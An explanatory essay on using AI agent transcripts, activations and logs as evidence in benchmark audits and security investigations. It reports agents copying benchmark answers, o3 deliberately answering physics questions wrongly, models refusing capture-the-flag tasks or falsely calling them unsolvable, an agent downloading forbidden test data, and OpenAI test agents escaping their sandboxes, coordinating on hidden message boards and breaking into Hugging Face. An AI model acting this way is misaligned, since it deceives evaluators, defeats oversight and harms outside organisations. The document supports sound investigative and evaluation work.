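When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed `halfway` and `done` as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In other examples, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in code it was reading or recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection. This might help an investigator establish whether an agent had noticed a danger it never mentioned in its messages.

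The method can also pick up signs of intent. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed `secretly` and `trick`. In some safety evaluations, it showed words like `fake` and `fictional`, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it otherwise hadn't. This is stronger evidence than the words alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. Someone with only a saved transcript can't run this kind of test, since deleting a sentence from the file doesn't change what the agent did.

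But a word list is harder to interpret than a sentence. `trick` could mean that an agent plans to deceive the user, or that it has noticed an email meant to deceive them both. The lens mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that captures only part of what it aims to find, so the model may have used a concept that isn't on the list.

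Written reasoning can supply context that the lens's word list lacks, and investigators can use the activations to check whether the reasoning left something out. If an agent explained a deletion as "remove temporary files" and the lens showed `secretly` just before the deletion, an investigator would have good reason to check which files it deleted, but not yet enough evidence to conclude that it lied.

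Ordinary transcripts don't contain activations, so to get them an investigator would have to run the same model again on the exact text it had at the time, including the raw reasoning and any shortened history. With an open model, anyone with suitable hardware and a complete record could try this. For a Claude Code session, only Anthropic could, since it has both the model and the key to the encrypted reasoning.

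## Reading transcripts to check benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, a program that marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The people who run benchmarks often publish only the pass rate, although they are better placed than most investigators to read transcripts. They choose the tasks, control the agent's computer and can save every session.

Suppose the failing cart test in the web shop were a benchmark task, and the grader only ran `pytest`. An agent that corrected the discount formula would pass, but so would one that edited the test to expect 95 instead of 90. Another agent might fail only because the environment lacked a package that the shop's code needs. A reader could tell these agents apart from a few lines of each transcript, but not from the scores alone.

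### What a pass or fail can hide

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that people who rely on a score infer up to three things from it: that the score reflects what the agent can do (internal validity), that this ability carries over to real work (external validity), and that the agent works safely (safety evaluation). To see where these inferences fail, the researchers read hundreds of public agent logs and compared the problems they found with reports from organisations that test AI models. Their "log analysis" covers the transcript, the agent's set-up and the grader's decision.

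Some agents score too well because they look up the answers. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents found solutions that people had posted on blogs. In a web research benchmark, agents came across the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. In SWE-bench, agents have to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and some used Git's log to find later versions of the code, which already contained the fix.

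Other agents score too low for reasons unrelated to ability. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures. Transluce, a research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% by installing missing Python packages. A grading bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. A model can also fail on purpose, but readers can see this in a transcript only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's o3, for example, reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would count against it.

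Even an accurate score may not predict how useful an agent will be. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass, often because of code quality or the project's own standards. A benchmark may also understate what agents can do if it limits how many tokens they use. On one set of cyber tasks, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million.

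A score is also a poor measure of safety. An agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes a Git branch both get zero, and an agent can pass despite taking a harmful step. In one study, web agents broke written rules in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

These examples establish that each problem occurs, but not how common it is, because they come from evaluations where someone looked and found something.

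### The τ-Bench study

In their own case study of τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues measure how much such problems can change a benchmark result. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change or cancel a booking. The agent has to talk with the customer, look up and change records in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. The grader checks the outcome against an answer key.

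The score was pass^5, which estimates the probability that five attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, its score for that task is:

C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)

Here C(c, 5) is the number of ways to pick five attempts from c. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This measure is strict. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt has only a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

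Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs of 13 models for tasks with a success rate below 5% and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern may mean the answer key is wrong, because stronger models are more likely to follow a policy that the key contradicts.

The researchers used these logs to write a step-by-step rubric for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied it to failed runs. The models first checked whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's request. If it had done neither, they looked for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or the database, or for instructions with more than one reasonable reading. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

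Reviewers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

Without those 25 tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated what the models could do by nearly 50%.

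But the two averages cover different tasks. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks equals 10.4 passes, and 40.0% over 25 tasks equals 10. So the models reliably passed almost none of the discarded tasks, and removing them halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number of passes. One would expect this if the answer keys were wrong, but it doesn't show how the models would do on corrected versions of those tasks. The search also started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so tasks that were simply hard were more likely to be dropped by mistake.

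The judge models were better at finding possibly faulty tasks than at deciding which ones were actually faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, and its judgments differed from the researchers' on 9 of the 50 tasks.

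The logs also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar pass^5 scores. In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A judge model identified these cases, and Kirgis and colleagues report no comparison of its labels with human labels.

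τ-Bench is not a terminal task, since the agent talks to a customer and calls a few fixed tools. But its transcripts have the same basic parts as a command-line session: instructions, tool calls and outputs. The method of comparing a failed run with the instructions and the answer key therefore carries over. For a coding benchmark, it could uncover a test that rejects a correct repair. The transcript is less complete at a terminal, though. In τ-Bench, the agent can change records only through tools that appear in the log, whereas a single shell command can start a script whose effects the transcript never records.

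### Objections to reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle with the objection that people should just build better benchmarks instead of analyzing logs, but they reply that agents will keep finding shortcuts nobody foresaw. Their case study supports log analysis for a more ordinary reason. Reading failed runs was a practical way to find τ-Bench's errors, most of which a careful designer could have avoided.

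Another objection is that only results matter in the real world, so an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut deserves to pass. The researchers reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. For instance, the fix in Git's log won't exist when a company asks the agent to repair a new bug.

Critics could also say that automated log analysis has the same problems as the benchmark. Language models read the logs using complicated rubrics, so someone then has to check their judgments. Having a model read million-token transcripts is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, and that a close reading of a few logs can be worth more than extra runs. Their figures only partly support this. The model judges caught nearly all the faulty tasks, but 27% of Sonnet's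 flags and 34% of GPT-5's were wrong.

### 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar problems in its own results. Its October 2025 case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covers nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. The agents had a Linux shell, a Python tool, two tools for taking compiled programs apart, and a tool for submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context or used 2.5 million tokens.

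The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To understand the scores, the researchers first read failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then used programs to measure the length of every transcript, the types of message in it and the tools the agent used. They also searched for set phrases and had a language model label individual messages in a smaller sample.

The most serious problem, which showed up in the transcript lengths, was that a model labelled B4 kept refusing to do the tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader counted these attempts as failures, which made B4 look less skilled than it may have been.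 UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

Other models gave up less openly. On difficult tasks, A1, B2 and B3 wrote long messages more often as the session went on, and called fewer tools when they did. In one message, which began "My dearest friend", A1 explained at length that the task was impossible without certain missing files. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the study, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

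The amount of commentary to read also varied by model. More than 75% of B5's visible commentary messages were empty, so a reader would have to rely on its commands and any saved reasoning.

The evidence for B4's refusals is strong because it comes from simple counts of nearly identical sentences. The language model's labels are weaker evidence because UK AISI assumed they were accurate without checking them against human labels. The model was also given only one message at a time, so it could miss anything that developed over several turns. The study doesn't show whether B4 would have attempted the tasks with different instructions.

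### Building a scanner and checking it

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, turn this kind of work into a procedure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to it. As CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains, the centre had already used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the steps with a scanner for refusals:

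1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether results on capture-the-flag tasks reflected the models' abilities.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that each model had the same number of attempts at each evaluation, and put the scores in a common format. This left 1,247 transcripts.
3. **Explore them.** Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the worst runs. Some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
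4. **Refine the question.** They now asked whether refusals were causing the failures, and listed the signs of a refusal, from an open apology to work on something irrelevant.
5. **Build the scanner.**
6. **Validate it** against labels from people.
7. **Use the results**, for example to rerun attempts in which a model refused.

Preparing the logs can remove evidence. An evaluator who studies only finished runs will never see a run that crashed because the agent deleted the wrong folder. Dubois and colleagues say the decision to exclude incomplete runs should depend on the purpose of the analysis.

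They also warn against skipping the manual reading. In the AgentHarm benchmark, error messages showed the models a folder named `/benchmark/`, which revealed that they were in a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

The refusal scanner began as a search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in many other ways. The researchers replaced it with a language model that sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal without any attempt. The language model read whole transcripts because a model might refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

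Scanners also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that the scanner explain its decision before giving a label and cite the messages it relied on, so that a person can check them. They used Inspect Scout, free software for scanning transcripts. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

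To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its answers. The sample should cover every category and include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, so that people can find what it misses. One careful person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a command failed, but judgements about harm or quality need several people because people often disagree about them.

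Two numbers then describe most of the scanner's performance. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of real cases that it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 400 samples labelled by one of the researchers, the refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of four categories 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

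While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. A second score on the same set can be too favourable, since the researchers had used that set to revise the definition. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric.

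Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. In a joint testing exercise that UK AISI published, two judge models disagreed with human annotators about whether agents had behaved safely in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages.

### When bad transcripts are rare

Suppose the agent did something seriously wrong in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and a scanner has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts.

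- True flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False flags: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 999) = about 8%

About 11 in every 12 flags are wrong, and the scanner misses 10 of the bad transcripts. The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 700 | 97% |
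| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The top row is close to B4's rate of refusals, where a flag would nearly always be right. Serious misconduct is probably much rarer.

Even when most flags are wrong, a scanner saves reviewers a lot of work. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing the 1,089 flags in the bottom row would take about 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for all the transcripts. But reviewers who have just dismissed eleven false flags may dismiss the twelfth out of habit, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. A manager could occasionally add a transcript with a known problem to check whether reviewers still notice it.

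A second scanner could cut the number of flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, flagging only the transcripts that both scanners flag would leave 81 true flags and about 10 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise to 89%, but the scanners would miss 19 bad transcripts instead of 10. Real scanners often share weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

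The right balance between false flags and missed cases depends on the purpose. An agent deleting a database is rare and easy for a person to confirm, so Kirgis and colleagues advise accepting more false flags in that case to miss fewer real ones. But someone who wants to link a behaviour to success or failure has to control both kinds of error.

Small validation sets give only rough estimates of these rates. If a scanner raised no false alarms on 400 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would mean about 750 false flags in 100,000. Measuring what the scanner misses is even harder. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts from this example would most likely contain none of the 10 missed cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples or first running a broader scanner. For instance, someone looking for agents that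 searched for answers online could flag all internet use and then label those transcripts by hand.

### Audit agents that search the record

A scanner looks for behaviour defined in advance, while an audit agent can search a record for evidence on whatever a person asks. Its accuracy therefore matters wherever investigators rely on AI analysts. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on a system that carries out scientific research. The system, also called DiscoveryAgent, searches the literature and writes and runs analysis code. It saves the state of the work and a readable summary after every query, and keeps its code in Git with each change labelled by round and query.

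The audit agents in these tests had a read-only set-up, with a shell and tools for reading and searching files but none for editing files or fetching web pages. A shell can normally change files too, so restricting the tools this way doesn't alone guarantee that an auditor leaves the record intact. Queen and colleagues also describe making the original records read-only in a different set-up that can rerun analyses.

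One test measured whether auditors could spot false claims in a research report. DiscoveryAgent, another research system called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent in a loop had all done the same task, classifying variable stars. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's report and altered 25 to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. An auditor then had to find the altered claims by checking all 50 against that system's records.

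With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 was 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 when it had only DiscoveryAgent's report. Marking every claim as false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor evidently missed most of the alterations without the records.

How the records were organised also mattered. Auditors did worse with those from Kosmos and the coding agent. In Kosmos's report, the researchers had raised the data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and auditors caught the change in only three of six audits. The relevant summary only referred to another file for the true value. The researchers had also removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. Auditors missed this in all three audits because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Of the three systems' records, the coding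 agent's folder of chronological logs, code and results is the closest to what most command-line users have.

Queen and colleagues designed both DiscoveryAgent and the test, though they report that the ranking held when they accounted for the type and difficulty of the alterations. Half of the claims in the test were false, far more than one would hope to find in a real report. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagged one of the 25 true ones would have an F1 of 0.96. If only one claim in 100 were false, an auditor with the same error rates would be right in only about a fifth of its flags. The test measures whether a report matches its records, which the researchers note doesn't make the science correct.

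In a separate study, eight people had an hour each to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper about DiscoveryAgent's work on proteins. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
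| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times as many valid errors. The group without the audit agent found only one planted error in total, so a second would have halved that ratio. The study also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the extra records. The other 19 findings in the audit group may include real faults as well as false alarms. In one session, the audit agent claimed there was a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

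An audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. The audit agent traced some of the predictions DiscoveryAgent was using to a download of the benchmark's held-out test data, which it had been instructed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the state saved at the end of round 5, tightened the sandbox and repeated the work from round 6. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison on the same benchmark because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

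## More than 1,000 agent sessions recovered from an attacker

Unlike people who run benchmarks, crime investigators cannot plan their records in advance. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS described an unusually complete find. An intruder had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine.

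According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the intruder ran Claude Code and Codex on the server itself, so the directory contained both agents' full local transcripts. The transcripts covered more than 1,000 sessions and included the user's prompts, the tool calls and what OALABS calls the model's "internal monologue". For Claude, the monologue was probably the provider's summary of the chain of thought, not the raw text. The directory also held tools that the models had written and logs from breaches of at least 14 companies.

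### Two users in one folder

The researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help them handle the large number of sessions. When they used it to sort the sessions by date, they found that two people had used the same copy of Claude Code.

The older sessions, about website design and other harmless projects, came from a software developer who was Czech, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February he copied the whole Claude installation to a server he controlled. The sessions include the break-in because the attacker used Claude for it.

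An investigator who assumed that one folder meant one user could have blamed the developer for the attacks. If the attacker also used the developer's login, the attacks would appear under the developer's account in Anthropic's logs too. Sorting the sessions by date separates most of the two men's activity, but both may have used the installation between 2 and 16 February, so a reader would also need to check what each session from those two weeks was about. It is also unclear how many sessions were the attacker's, since OALABS gives "more than 1,000" both for all the sessions it recovered and for the attacker's.

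Software can also mistake an agent's messages for a user's. Kramer reports that the session parser in Blacklight, his toolkit for examining agent files, at first counted agents' messages as typed by a person. The error only inflated a total, but in a criminal case it could attribute an agent's words to a suspect.

### What the sessions showed about the attacker

The prompts showed what the attacker wanted, but many were vague and left Claude to work out the details, as the researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. His victims would have seen only the finished work, which might have suggested a more skilled attacker. Anthropic (2026) warns in its September threat intelligence report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Investigators can recover some of that information from prompts.

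Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, used prompts in this way in August 2026. One user understood mail queues and how email providers limit senders, but left the programming and repairs to the AI. Talos rated him an intermediate-to-advanced email operator and a novice-to-intermediate developer. For another user, Talos had no conversations, only files such as his standing instructions and notes. It judged with medium confidence that he spoke French. His permission file listed 121 command patterns the agent could run without asking, which is evidence that he chose to let it work unsupervised.

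In the OALABS case, the tool calls and outputs showed what the agents did and what came back. Claude also wrote a report on each successful target, estimating what the data might be worth. The model wrote these reports itself, so they need checking against the outputs. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes how an agent's unsupported claim of success carried over into later tasks, which continued even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. A count of breaches based only on agents' reports could contain similar errors. OALABS also had the files and logs that the attacks produced, which makes its count of 14 breaches more credible.

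Nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made any money. According to SlashGear, one of the machines he breached had a Bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted.

The transcripts recorded nine policy-violation warnings from Claude and one from Codex. Help Net Security reports that most came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. The warnings are useful evidence of what he knew, since he continued after the tools issued them. But searching for them would have been a poor way to find his sessions, because the whole collection contained only ten. The search would also have flagged the researchers, who triggered several warnings while building ASF Triage.

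### Whether the user was telling the truth

The attacker told the agents that he was doing authorised red-team work, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The transcript is good evidence that he made this claim, but not that it was true. To check that, an investigator would ask the companies whether they had hired him and look for a contract that named the systems he could test.

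Some of his other requests make the claim hard to believe. He asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen information could bring, and Claude ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". A more careful criminal might not have asked for this. OALABS notes that often the only difference between a legitimate exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report, so an honest tester's transcript could look incriminating to someone who had not seen the contract.

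Talos checked a user's claim against outside records. The email operator told the model that the people on his mailing lists had been members of his old social site, and the model accepted this, but elsewhere he had described the lists as separate third-party audiences. Forum posts and blogs from 2009 to 2011 also described the site as collecting members' address books and sending invitations to people who had never signed up. The transcripts also contained drafts for a later email campaign, but Talos notes that the transcripts do not confirm that anyone sent them.

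### Identifying the attacker

Two sessions unrelated to any victim helped to identify the attacker. In one, he asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. SlashGear reports that OALABS at first suspected he had planted the résumé to mislead investigators, but later accepted it as his. In the other, he thought someone had broken into one of his own servers and asked Claude to list its connections. The list included home broadband IP addresses in Addis Ababa, and he inadvertently confirmed to the agent that one was his.

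The list of connections is stronger evidence than the résumé, because anyone can paste another person's résumé into a prompt, and this installation was already full of another person's work. The addresses came from a command's output, so faking them would have meant routing real connections through Addis Ababa. But several people can share a home connection, and only the internet provider's records would show whose it was. The researchers concluded that the attacker was a young man based in Addis Ababa. They also relied on what Help Net Security calls "other corroborating evidence", which it does not specify.

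In a separate case, the security company CloudSEK linked a second server to an attacker without using his conversations with the agent. His files contained the server's cryptographic identity key and the results of a scan he had run on it. About 800 lines of gateway logs also showed the server passing requests to a language model during one of his intrusions.

### A record that survived by mistake

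OALABS could read these sessions only because the attacker ran his agents on a compromised server, whose owner was able to download the transcripts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the prompt histories Talos studied were online by accident. Attackers who delete their files or turn off transcripts are less likely to appear in such studies, so the published cases probably make attackers who use AI look more careless than they are.

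An intruder on a victim's machine can also edit or delete the transcripts stored there. *Lab Notes* (2026), a guide to using Claude Code's session logs as forensic evidence, advises companies to send agent logs to a protected destination and set an alert for bulk changes or deletions. This protects the logs of a company's own agents. When the agent runs on an attacker's machine, the model provider may have the most useful surviving copy.

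### Passwords, code and private matters

The developer's transcripts were valuable evidence, but they also exposed his work to the attacker and then to the researchers. Others were affected too, since the working directory contained other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives.

Kramer, who works at the security company SpecterOps, says the sessions on a developer's computer can reveal commands that contain passwords, pieces of private code, the addresses of internal systems, and how the company releases its software. An intruder could use the sessions to choose the next target even if they contained no passwords. Kramer considers local agent data easier to read than browser data or most stored credentials.

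Deleting a secret from its original file does not remove the copy in the transcript. If the agent in the web shop session had read the shop's payment account key from a settings file, the owner would have to cancel the key to make that copy harmless.

Agents also keep login files separately from their transcripts. These can contain an access token, which lets a program use the account, and a refresh token, which can obtain a new access token when the old one expires. Someone who had copied these files could therefore still use the account even if the user deleted old sessions.

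The owner may never learn that someone has copied a transcript. The alert that *Lab Notes* recommends detects changes and deletions, not copying. Kramer explains that the usual file monitoring on a Mac does not confirm that anyone read a file, and that Windows records reads only if an administrator turns on auditing for those files.

### Keeping, deleting and redacting

A case at Anthropic shows why old transcripts matter. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts from its own tests to share with METR, the company found a set that its earlier search had missed. They revealed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default on a user's computer, the evidence from January would have been gone months earlier.

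Those were a company's records of its own tests. Developers' daily sessions contain more private material, so keeping them all for years is harder to justify. The main choices have different costs:

| Choice | What a thief could get | What an investigator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything on the developer's computer | Years of sessions | Anything that someone edits or deletes |
| Delete after 30 days | About a month of sessions | Evidence of incidents that come to light later |
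| Redact recognised secrets | Private code, personal matters and any secrets the software missed | Details that the software removed by mistake |
| Keep a protected copy and delete the local one sooner | Recent sessions, or everything if the protected store is breached | Little, if the copy was made before any tampering |

Redaction software often looks for patterns, such as the characters that begin a certain kind of key. Kramer warns that Blacklight's pattern search may produce many false positives. Redacting a false positive can destroy evidence. For example, Git identifies each saved version of a project by a long string of letters and digits, which software could mistake for a key. If the software removes that string, an investigator may not know which version the agent changed. Pattern searches can also miss a secret in ordinary words, such as when someone writes in a prompt that the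 administrator's password is the name of the street outside the office.

Replacing each secret with a consistent label helps. If one password becomes `SECRET-7` everywhere, a reader can see that the agent found it in one session and used it in another, without learning the password. The company would need to store any list that matches labels to real passwords more securely than the transcripts.

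Where the law doesn't require longer storage, most companies could sensibly keep a redacted copy of each session in a protected store and delete the files on developers' computers after a short time. They would also need to restrict who can search the store. When an employee asks a work agent to improve a résumé, the session is the same kind that helped OALABS identify the attacker, and a manager with access could learn from it that the employee is looking for another job.

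## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, several organisations held parts of the record and no investigator had all of it. The OALABS researchers, by contrast, found an attacker's transcripts together in one folder.

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed test environment. Some of them reached the internet, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content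 the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

### Two companies with half the story each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model the attackers had used.

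OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects, evidently unaware that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 19 July OpenAI traced an attack on one of its internal systems to its own cybersecurity tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

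OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test runs through credentials that both it and Hugging Face had on record, but the transcripts of those runs contained much plainer evidence. In one, an agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Apparently nobody at OpenAI had read such passages in time to stop the attack.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in early July agents overloaded an internal package repository, a store of software they could install, and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had compromised the repository and were using it as a message board, and cleared the board. Two days later, the agents had built another one in a different way.

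Clearing the first board also destroyed evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. They saw one transcript from before that date and none of the messages from the preceding ten days. OpenAI told them that they weren't missing any critical steps, but they could not verify this.

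### Hugging Face's 17,613 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox, a rented computing environment that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base. The logs recorded commands the agents had sent. Hugging Face then matched these commands with its own servers' records of what happened when they arrived.

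Matching the agents' logs against Hugging Face's server records matters because a logged command may have achieved nothing. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents also left decoy activity, which Hugging Face had to separate from real damage. The server records were better evidence of damage than the agents' logs because they came from the systems under attack.

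Hugging Face's technical report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, released on 27 July 2026, describes the resulting timeline. The company's online replay of the attack, which has the same title, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. This total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have taken more.

Nobody could have read all this during the attack. The table combines daily counts from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* with an assumed reading time of one minute per action.

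| Date | Actions | Hours to read at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 63 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 19 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 128 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 65 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 19 |
| Total | 17,613 | 294 |

Reading every action at one minute each would take about twelve days without sleep, or 37 eight-hour working days. On 11 July the agents averaged more than five actions a minute, so that day's log alone would take more than five days of nonstop reading. A minute per action is optimistic, because the agents had encrypted many of their commands and someone had to decode them first.

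Hugging Face therefore had language models read the log. The models put the events in order, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and helped decode the encrypted parts. The company says this took hours instead of days. Its disclosure gives no error rate for the models, though the company could check their conclusions against the server records.

It first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. Analysing the attack required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

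Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. This also meant that the working credentials in the log did not have to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible advice, but a small company may not have the hardware to run a large model, or anyone who knows how to use it for this kind of work.

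### Finding who wrote each message

Unlike Hugging Face, the METR and Redwood team had the agents' transcripts, including their raw chains of thought. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

The messages were hard to understand on their own. Agents had to fit each one into a folder name, so they wrote in strings of capital letters and abbreviations, and signed with made-up names. The investigators at first took PHASEONE, a recurring word, for a stage in a joint project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

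To understand a message, they traced it to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Agents posted by making tool calls, so each message on the board should also appear in its writer's transcript. After finding the tool call, they could read the reasoning before it to see what the agent meant. They could also find agents that had read the message and see how those agents responded.

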